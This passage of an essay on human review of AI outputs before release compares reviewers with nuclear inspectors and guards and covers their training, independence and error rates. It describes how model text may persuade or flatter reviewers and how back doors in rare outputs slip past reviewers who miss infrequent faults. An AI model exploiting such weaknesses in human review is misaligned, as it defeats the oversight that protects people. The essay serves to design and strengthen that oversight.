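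A laboratory could also require its researchers to review part-time instead of relying on career reviewers. If 2,500 researchers each gave one day a week, they would supply the hours of 500 full-time reviewers, and their knowledge would stay current. But they would also submit requests of their own, and knowing that a colleague will soon judge those requests gives them a reason to be lenient. The laboratory would therefore want at least one of the two readers to be someone who never submits requests.

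### Inspectors who already do similar work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to its *Training the Nuclear Watchdogs* (2006), it had 250 inspectors of some 70 nationalities and trained 20 to 30 new ones each year. A more recent press figure, from the headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, is 350. The recruits are experienced professionals, usually with degrees in nuclear physics, chemistry or engineering. At 30 recruits a year, a laboratory starting from nothing would need 28 years to reach a staff of 830, even if nobody left. The agency presumably trains so few because it is mostly replacing inspectors who leave, so a laboratory could train people faster, but it would need many more instructors.

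The IAEA's 2025 vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, states that inspectors take up their duties after a six-month training programme. Another IAEA page describes an intensive three-month course that ends in an examination. These courses teach already qualified people how to inspect, so they are a guide only to the last stage of a reviewer's preparation, not to the years of chemistry before it. Asked what kept him up at night, a former head of the agency's safeguards department named a lack of qualified staff, including the people who review and analyse the data.

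The World (2013) followed a class of 18 new inspectors. They had given up much higher private-sector salaries for a job that keeps inspectors on the road more than half the time. They seemed to share a sense that they were about to do some good in the world. An AI laboratory can pay better than an international agency, but its reviewers would see colleagues nearby doing the research that the reviewers themselves had trained for. The laboratory would probably have to offer reviewers comparable pay and a way back into research.

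An inspector makes far fewer checks than a reviewer would, and each takes much longer. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2023 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and spent over 14,000 calendar days there. The IAEA reported similar totals for 2024, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 verifications for 2025. With 350 inspectors, that is about nine verifications per inspector per year, averaging between four and five days on site. A reviewer who reads 20 outputs a day, at 15 minutes each, reads 4,400 in 220 days.

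The agency can manage with so few people partly because devices monitor sites between visits. Xinhua reports that the agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has touched the material since the last visit, so inspectors don't need to measure it again. Laboratories can copy this only for text that reviewers have already cleared. A digital signature would show that nobody had altered the electrolyte recipe since its release, so a second chemist could use it without another inspection. Reviewers would still need to read a new recipe in full.

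The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors permanently at the plants it regulates. In 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them. Many come from the navy's nuclear programme or from industry, and others come straight from college. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) sets out courses, a site readiness assessment and a practical assessment board. The board has at least three members and tests how candidates would handle likely situations. Qualified inspectors take refresher training every three years on the type of reactor they inspect.

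| | Number of people | Preparation | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA inspectors | 250 in 2006; 350 in a recent press figure | Six-month programme | About 3,000 verifications a year |
| NRC resident inspectors | About 150 in 2022 | Courses, site assessment, examination board | Daily observation, at least two inspectors per plant |
| Reviewers in the example | 500 on any one day | No established programme | 10,000 outputs a day |

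The two inspectorates together employ about as many people as one laboratory would need on an ordinary day to read each output once. One covers most of the world's civilian nuclear facilities, and the other every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States.

### What reviewers have in common with guards

Holding AI outputs for review is like guarding a vault. Some of the contents may be dangerous, people outside have good reasons to want them, and someone has to decide what comes out. Facilities that hold nuclear weapons and weapons material have developed rules for the people who do this job, and several of those rules also suit reviewers of AI outputs.

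One is continuous vetting. The US Department of Energy runs a Human Reliability Program for people whose jobs give them access to nuclear weapons or the material for making them, including some of the guards. They need a high-level security clearance, and the department recertifies them every year after a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests, and a check of their security file. Managers who have doubts about someone can take them off duty immediately. The yearly repetition is the useful part for a laboratory, because a reviewer who was reliable when hired may since have run into debt or developed a grudge. However, vetting only assesses whether people are trustworthy, and a loyal reviewer can still overlook a back door.

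The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Organisations that borrow the rule can easily neglect this requirement for understanding. If a programmer countersigns a chemist's verdict on an electrolyte, only the chemist has actually checked it.

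Requiring two approvals also protects against a reviewer who means harm. Suppose five of the 500 reviewers would knowingly pass a bad output. If one reviewer reads each output and there are ten bad outputs a day, one of the five receives a bad output about every ten days. If two reviewers must both approve and the laboratory picks them at random, the chance that both are among the five is (5/500) × (4/499), or about 1 in 12,500, and a bad output reaches such a pair about once in three and a half years. This works only with a large pool. If there are ten chemists and two of them are corrupt, a random pair has a 1 in 45 chance of being those two.

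A laboratory can have two reviewers watch each other, as nuclear workers do under the two-person rule, and still get independent readings. The reviewers can sit in the same room, so that neither can copy a dangerous text unnoticed, and record their verdicts separately.

Guards also do not work for the people who want to get in. The NRC enforces this separation strictly for its resident inspectors, who typically live in the same communities as the plant's staff. It discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, makes them disclose any earlier relationship with staff or contractors, and limits them to seven years at any one plant. AI laboratories would find this separation harder, because the people who can follow a frontier model's chemistry or code come from the same few universities and companies as the people who would receive it. The NRC can move an inspector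 to another plant, but a single laboratory can only move reviewers between research teams. Laboratories could share a pool of reviewers if they were willing to let people who also work for their competitors read unreleased research.

Finally, a guard who is not satisfied can keep the door shut without anyone else's agreement. An NRC resident inspector has less power. The inspector reports a problem to the plant's operators and to NRC management, which considers whether to take enforcement action, and the plant may keep running in the meantime. Reviewers of AI outputs would need an inspector's knowledge and a guard's power to block a release.

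### Where the comparison fails

A guard compares a face and a badge with a list that someone else drew up. This takes attention but no knowledge of physics, and anyone can check afterwards whether the visitor was on the list. Reviewers have no list of safe electrolyte recipes, so they have to judge the content themselves, and two competent chemists may disagree about it.

The lack of a list also weakens a reviewer's authority. To get an unlisted visitor past a guard, a manager has to change the list or order the guard to ignore it, and either act is easy to see. But a manager who wants an output released can tell the reviewer that she has misread the chemistry, and may be right. The log should therefore record the argument whenever somebody persuades a reviewer to change a verdict.

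Another difference from guarding plutonium is that the material under review can persuade the reviewer. The model's text may contain reassurance, flattery or a false explanation of a suspicious step. A prison would be a closer comparison, since prisoners can talk to their guards and sometimes win them over. Vetting can screen out people who would take a bribe, but it helps little here because a good argument for a bad recipe works on honest people too.

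A guard can protect a vault for thirty years without learning what is in it, but a reviewer has to read a weapon recipe in order to withhold it. The laboratory cannot take back what the reviewer remembers when they leave the job. Extra reviewers therefore make a dangerous output less likely to be released by mistake but more likely to be leaked by staff. This does not matter for a wrong quantity in a battery recipe, since knowing about the mistake harms nobody. For weapons material, a laboratory would do better to have its software send suspect outputs straight to a very small, closely vetted group, even though those outputs will often have to wait for review.

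A vault also has few visitors. If a handful of people ask to enter each day, a guard can spend ten minutes on each and turn away anyone doubtful with little disruption. The example laboratory produces as many outputs in seven hours as the IAEA makes verifications in a year. Its reviewers raise about 500 false alarms a day, and each one delays a colleague who did nothing wrong. Guards seldom have to disappoint so many legitimate visitors, and managers would soon hear complaints about the reviewers.

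### Who can overrule or dismiss a reviewer

A reviewer's right to refuse does little good if the people whose work it delays can have the reviewer removed. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no more specific reasons.

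The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

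The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right, and none of the three was a reviewer in the sense used here. But reviewers would be more vulnerable to this kind of dispute than most employees. They read sensitive material all day, so their employer needs strict secrecy rules, and those rules make it easy to justify dismissing them. A reviewer who shows an alarming output to an outsider may be breaking a legitimate rule while doing what the job is for. A laboratory can reduce this ambiguity by naming in advance some outsiders reviewers may always speak to, and by having someone other than its research managers decide whether a reviewer has broken the rules.

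Bringing in outsiders is another way to secure independence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will study the company's models, tests and monitoring from the inside. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years.

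Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot. Transluce accepts no payment, has editorial control of its report, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on further access, and may request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and inspection before release would mostly concern those models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there.

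*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argued that the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

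Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months earlier, had recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a concern. A six-week visit with one report falls well short of that, though it is more than outsiders usually get. Drawing on her work as an auditor, August writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable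 AI* (2026) that what outsiders learn about a system's failures generally depends on the goodwill of its builders.

None of the published terms lets an assessor hold back an output. The assessors could usefully audit an inspection system, for instance by reading the log and asking why managers overruled particular refusals, but someone else would have to review the outputs.

Government inspectors have a firmer position because a plant cannot choose or dismiss them, but governments can weaken inspection too. In March 2026 the NRC estimated that changes to its oversight would cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. It explained that some areas had taken up a lot of inspection time while producing very few findings. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. In April the commissioners decided to hand over security drills at power plants to the plants' own operators, as Nuclear News'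 *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports. The operators will lead the drills by 2028, with the NRC observing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that Congress required agency-led drills after the September 11 attacks, and links the change to growing political interference with the commission.

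Inspectors may find very few problems because the plants are safe, or because operators take more care when somebody is looking. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", and said some of the findings were significant for safety. Reviewers at an AI laboratory would face the same argument for cuts after any year with few findings. If one output in a thousand were bad, most reviewers would go weeks at a time without seeing anything wrong.

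## Selecting and training reviewers

Reviewers cannot learn this job from ordinary work alone. Someone who reads 4,400 outputs a year, of which one in a thousand is bad, will see only four or five bad ones. If she catches 70 percent of them, she catches about three. The others are released, and usually nobody tells her, so she doesn't learn from those mistakes. Training therefore has to show reviewers more bad outputs than they would see on the job.

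### What a reviewer has to learn

A laboratory can teach a chemist to recognize the errors models make in chemistry, but it can't turn a programmer into a chemist with a short course. A tired colleague leaves out steps or writes something obviously garbled, while a model may produce a complete and fluent electrolyte recipe with one plausible but wrong quantity, or cite a safety limit that does not exist. The reviewer learns where to look for such errors, for instance by checking quantities against one another and cited values against a reference book.

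A reviewer also has to notice when a text is trying to influence her. Warning signs include reassurance in place of a calculation, praise for the reader's expertise, and any remark addressed to the reviewer. In *Boxing AIs*, a checklist for developers of high-risk models, Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi recommend that people who deal with a dangerous model be trained to resist persuasion and work apart from its developers.

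Knowing when to stop reading may be the hardest skill to teach reviewers, because specialists take pride in working things out. If a chemist accepts an odd step only after forty minutes of reading, the text may have misled her. A fixed rule is safer. She escalates if the text addresses her, if she still can't explain a step in her own words after ten minutes, or if the material looks useful for a weapon, since reading further would only add to her knowledge of how to make one.

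### Choosing people

Qualifications do not reliably predict who will review well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers for a journal before publication, and compared their answers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Most of the factors they asked about, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict good reviews. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites other data in which a background in statistics or epidemiology did predict higher ratings. Both results are weak evidence about how well reviewers catch faults, because editors also give higher ratings to reviews that are clear and constructive.

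A laboratory can test applicants by giving them a sample of the work. In one day, a candidate could read 20 outputs from their own field, ten of which contain a known fault. Ten faults are too few to rank good candidates, but enough to justify rejecting someone who finds only two, even a distinguished chemist.

### Why a lecture does little

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly divided about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, into three groups. One attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package with five exercises, and the third had no training. The researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and asked every reviewer to review all three over the course of the trial.

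| Average number of major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| About six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error, but they still missed two-thirds of the errors. By the last paper, the difference between trained and untrained reviewers was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The trained reviewers' scores had risen slightly, so they had not obviously forgotten what they learned. The untrained reviewers had partly caught up, perhaps through practice, and the last paper may also have been easier.

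Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. All the papers deserved rejection, and on the second one 92 percent of the self-study group and 84 percent of the workshop group recommended it, against 76 percent of the untrained. The self-study group still recommended rejection most often on the last paper. But the trial included no sound papers, so reviewers who had become harsher would have produced the same result. A laboratory that tested its trainees only on flawed outputs could fail to notice that training had made them reject more sound ones.

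Other attempts to train reviewers have done little better. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* and concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of peer reviews, though most of the evidence was of low certainty. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) paired new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three papers and found no improvement in their later reviews. Results were better for the narrower task of spotting missing information in reports of clinical trials. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who had trained with an online tool did this more accurately than journals' usual process. They had a definite list of things to look for,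 and the study cannot separate the effect of their training from that of the tool.

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, are probably the closest thing in office life to an AI output that manipulates its reader. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each month the employer sent everyone a fake phishing email. People who clicked saw a lesson in one of four formats or, in the control group, only an error page. The lessons lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Failure rates varied far more between emails, from 1.8 percent for one about an Outlook password to 30.8 percent for one about vacation policy.

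More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent. Those who finished an interactive lesson, which made them answer questions, were 19 percent less likely to fail later than those who received one but did not finish it. Finishing a page of static advice brought no such benefit. Part of the difference may be that people who finish interactive lessons were already less likely to fail.

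Requiring reviewers to finish their training may not be enough. The hospital also had a compulsory annual security course, and employees who had just taken it clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it many months before. The timing was not randomly assigned, but a useful course should have produced some difference between the two groups.

### Practice with answers

Training has worked better for airport baggage screeners. Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues followed 97 screeners who practised for about 20 minutes a week over eight months (*Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*). The software combined images of weapons with X-rays of passenger bags, showed screeners after every answer whether it was right, and adapted the difficulty to each person's performance.

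The screeners took the same kind of test at the start, middle and end, each time with 256 images, half of which contained a threat. Their performance improved substantially, most of all for home-made bombs, which few of them had seen before. They improved mainly by catching more threats, and they also became faster at spotting them. Michel and colleagues withheld the scores for security reasons, and they had no comparison group. Screeners who practised more improved more, but they may also have been more motivated. Later experiments at two other airports did compare programs, and screeners who spent the same time on conventional software improved little or not at all. CASRA, a Swiss centre for research on security screening, attributes success to training that adapts to the individual and uses a large, representative library of images.

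The amount of practice explains much of the contrast with the BMJ trial. At 15 seconds or less per image, a screener sees at least 80 bags in a 20-minute session, and nearly 2,800 over eight months of weekly sessions. The BMJ's package had five exercises. A chemist can learn from a lecture that models get quantities wrong, but not that she skims tables. She can learn that by seeing the correct answer straight after her verdict, while she still remembers what she read and what she skipped. She also needs to hear about her false alarms, or she could do well in practice by flagging everything.

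Inspection is harder to practise than baggage screening. At 15 minutes per output, 2,800 cases would take 700 hours. Short excerpts with one fault each would take less time, but reviewers cannot learn from them to notice contradictions between pages. Practice may also help only with similar faults. Michel and colleagues cite a study in which screeners got better at finding unfamiliar objects that resembled the ones they had practised on, except for knives. A reviewer who has seen a hundred wrong quantities may still overlook a missing instruction to ventilate the room.

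### Losing the skill again

Reviewers will probably use AI tools that highlight suspicious passages, and a study of colonoscopy gives some reason to worry that their own skill may decline as a result. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the 648 examinations they did without it.

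A six-point fall would be serious, but its cause is uncertain. The clinics' workload nearly doubled between the two periods because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list. The patients also differed somewhat, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

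In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, by contrast, endoscopists went on finding more adenomas even with the software off. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data, examinations without the software found more large and advanced adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could also be responsible. The equivalent danger in inspecting AI outputs would be a tool that flags every clumsy sentence and distracts the reviewer from a back door.

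If the Polish result is real, regular unaided work is not enough to preserve the skill, because those doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the software. A laboratory should therefore test its reviewers without AI help, and not assume that working one day a week without it will preserve their skill. New reviewers should also learn without AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, warns that trainees who only ever work with AI may never learn to tell when it is wrong.

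### Making the job bearable

Even a well-trained reviewer has to stay interested. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with a total of 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience marking student work. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking everything themselves, and found this inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored or useless, and some did not know who was responsible for the final mark.

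Workshop participants wanted a clear role, a better understanding of the AI, a sense that their work mattered, and contact with colleagues. One participant, who set out to save students from failing unfairly, enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve points for designers to consider, including variety, feedback, and some freedom over when and how to do the work. The workshops were small and did not measure whether any of this helps people catch errors.

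One group of participants wanted a "Board of Shame" for odd answers. Reviewers could have a similar board for interesting faults, provided they post only after recording their verdicts. Letting reviewers choose what to read would be a mistake, since several participants were drawn to the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Two groups liked some form of friendly chatbot with a human name. That would also be a mistake here, since Faas and colleagues warn that it may increase bias, and part of a reviewer's job is to avoid being swayed by how likeable a machine seems.

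### A worked training plan

The following plan is for a chemist who will read 20 outputs a day. Its lengths and pass marks are illustrative.

| Stage | Time | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 1 day | Reads 20 outputs, 10 of them bad |
| Excerpts | 2 weeks | Judges about 60 short passages a day, with the answer after each |
| Full outputs | 4 weeks | Reads 20 outputs a day, a third of them bad, with the answer after each |
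| Examination | 1 week | Reads 100 outputs, 40 of them bad, without answers or AI help |
| Shadow reading | 4 weeks | Reads real outputs, but her verdict does not count |
| Upkeep | 1 hour a week and 2 days a quarter | Practises, and takes a short retest |

The excerpts come first because they provide about 600 cases in two weeks. The trainee then reads full outputs to learn to stay attentive through a long text and compare its parts. In four weeks she sees about 130 bad outputs, as many as she would meet in 30 years of ordinary work. The other two-thirds are harmless, so she also learns what not to flag. Some cases should contain flattery or false reassurance, and others should be hard enough that the right answer is to escalate.

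Specialists can make known-bad cases by putting a fault into an output that several people have already checked, or take them from the laboratory's log of past failures. The examination needs cases that no trainee has seen, or it would test memory. It also needs consistent difficulty, so that no trainee passes just because she got easy cases. The phishing experiment shows how much results can vary from one case to another.

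To pass the examination, a trainee has to catch at least 28 of the 40 bad outputs and flag no more than 6 of the 60 harmless ones. The examination is long because a short one is unreliable. With only ten bad outputs and a pass mark of seven, someone who catches half of all faults would reach the pass mark 17 percent of the time, and would have a 43 percent chance of reaching it at least once in three attempts. With 40 bad outputs, the same person reaches the pass mark less than 1 percent of the time, while someone who catches 85 percent of faults almost always does. A trainee who flags 5 percent of harmless outputs stays within the limit on false alarms 97 percent of the time, and one who flags 20 percent does so 3 percent of the time. Anyone who fails gets more practice and one more attempt with new cases.

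Passing the test shows that a candidate can find faults when she knows there are many. In shadow reading, she reviews outputs in which faults are only as common as in real work, while qualified reviewers make the actual decisions. She then compares her verdicts with theirs, and both sides explain any differences. This stage also shows whether she can stand the job before the laboratory depends on her.

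Retests guard against a slow loss of skill, which reviewers are unlikely to notice in themselves. Airport screeners also must renew their certification. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the benefit of security training had vanished after four or five months, so a yearly retest would leave a long gap. In this plan, each quarterly retest has 40 outputs, 20 of them bad, and the reviewer again works without AI help. A reviewer who catches fewer than ten of the bad ones stops clearing outputs until she has retrained, and colleagues should reread a sample of what she has released since she last passed. Someone with a true catch rate of 70 percent would score that low less than 2 percent of the time.

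Weekly practice and retests take up nearly 8 percent of a reviewer's reading time. A laboratory that needs 500 reviewers on any one day would need about 40 more to make up for the lost time.

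## How many faults inspectors catch in other fields

A trainee who catches 70 percent of bad outputs in an examination where 40 in 100 are bad will probably catch a smaller share at work, where 1 in 1,000 is bad. Researchers have measured this drop in people who search luggage for weapons and X-rays for tumours. They have also planted errors in scientific papers and computer code, which are closer to what a reviewer of AI outputs would read, and counted how many errors readers found.

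### Rare faults are easier to miss

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched simulated baggage images for targets. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets they missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Some misses in such experiments happen because people get used to pressing the key for "nothing there". In a later experiment, people caught mistakes of this kind when they were allowed to correct their last answer. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on an output and then writes down her reasons is unlikely to make such mistakes.

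Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether specialists also miss rare targets in their real work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at one hospital, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their laboratory readings, but that would more likely have made them less careful there than in the clinic.

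The usual explanation is that people raise their threshold for calling something a fault. Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every output and flags those that exceed her threshold. Her skill is how well her suspicion separates bad outputs from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, measures this skill as *d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *c* is her catch rate, *f* is her false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of bad outputs and flags 5 percent of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2.17. If she raises her threshold until her false-alarm rate falls to 1 percent, with no change in skill, her catch rate falls to 44 percent.

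If every reviewer in the example laboratory did this, daily false alarms would fall from about 500 to 100. Managers would welcome that, but the laboratory would also release between five and six of its ten bad outputs a day instead of three.

Raising the threshold for flagging an output is often sensible when bad outputs are rare. Suppose an odd step in a recipe is 100 times more likely to appear in a bad output than in a harmless one. If half of all outputs are bad, an output with that step has a 99 percent chance of being bad. If one in a thousand is bad, the chance is only 9 percent, so most outputs with that step are harmless. But if a missed fault does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being bad. Reviewers therefore need to know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and managers should not judge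 them by how often their flags prove correct.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their skill did not change significantly. Professionals' thresholds rose about as much as novices'. The true rise may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. In most of the experiments, rare targets had a prevalence of 2 to 5 percent, far higher than one in a thousand.

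The hospital experiment fits this explanation only loosely. The radiologists' false-alarm rate was 27 percent in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic. A threshold change of that size should have raised their misses from 12 percent to about 17, but misses rose to 30. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 healthy cases, so chance could explain the gap, but the radiologists may also have stopped searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses mainly to drifting attention, based on a study of 60 volunteers who searched for either common or rare targets. The remedy depends on whether reviewers notice an odd step but let it pass because their threshold is high, or never take it in because their minds have wandered. In the first case, making them explain each step might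 help.

Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every item whether they had been right, presumably because they were repeatedly told that nothing was there. In sorting tasks without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite and start counting milder and milder cases as examples of the rare thing. A reviewer who seldom learns whether a real output was bad might therefore start flagging clumsy but harmless text.

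The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, and they also raised false alarms. This gives some support for regular practice on sets where faults are common, but it suggests that practice works partly by making inspectors more willing to report a fault.

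People also seem to miss more of the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen airport luggage for 78 banned items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players lose nothing by missing an item, so professionals may do better. Still, if one AI output in a thousand is bad and one bad output in fifty contains a back door, back doors appear in only one output in 50,000. A reviewer could have a high overall catch rate and still miss most of them.

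### Attention over a shift

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. To study this, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance fell after half an hour, and he recommended half-hour shifts. Airport screeners in Europe still work under similar limits.

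In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues counted 608 studies of vigilance but only four done in real working conditions. One was the wartime radar report. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators, and a third found that baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. In the fourth, from Norway, radiologists detected about 5 percent fewer cancers by the hundredth case than in the first ten.

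Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 specialists. The specialists detected cancer at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 cases. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.24 percent at the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. They had apparently raised their threshold for calling women back and searched for less time, without measurable harm. The data are observational, but many pairs of specialists had read their batches in opposite orders, so the analysis could rule out distortion from differences between the women at the start and end of a batch.

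In Mackworth's test, an observer who missed a signal couldn't look again, but a mammogram or an AI output stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Radiologists could also choose when to take a break. These differences suggest that reviewers don't need compulsory breaks every half hour, though managers should let them stop when they want to. Workload may matter more. In a study of 22 baggage screeners, catch rates fell over time mainly when images arrived quickly.

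None of this shows that a reviewer can read well for five hours a day. Half of the English mammograms took 36 seconds or less to read, and most of the sessions in the analysis were far shorter than a working day. A reviewer has to keep a four-page argument in mind, which may tire her in a different way. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming their result holds for other tasks.

### Planted errors in papers and code

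In 1998, researchers at the BMJ inserted eight weaknesses into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to about 420 peer reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Knowing the authors' names, having to sign their reports, or knowing they were in a study made no significant difference. Reviewers in the BMJ's later training trial did slightly better, finding about three of nine errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another experiment, in which 68 percent of reviewers did not notice that a made-up paper's results failed to support its conclusions. That fault resembles a contradiction between two pages of an electrolyte recipe, where each page looks fine by itself.

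These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, since someone who has found two good reasons to reject a paper may not bother to list a third. They also measure the share of faults found, while an inspection system needs to catch faulty outputs. A reader who has an independent 25 percent chance of noticing each of eight weaknesses will notice at least one 90 percent of the time. If an AI output has only one fault, the same reader has a 25 percent chance of catching it. Testing reviewers on planted items with several faults each would therefore greatly overstate how often they catch outputs with a single fault.

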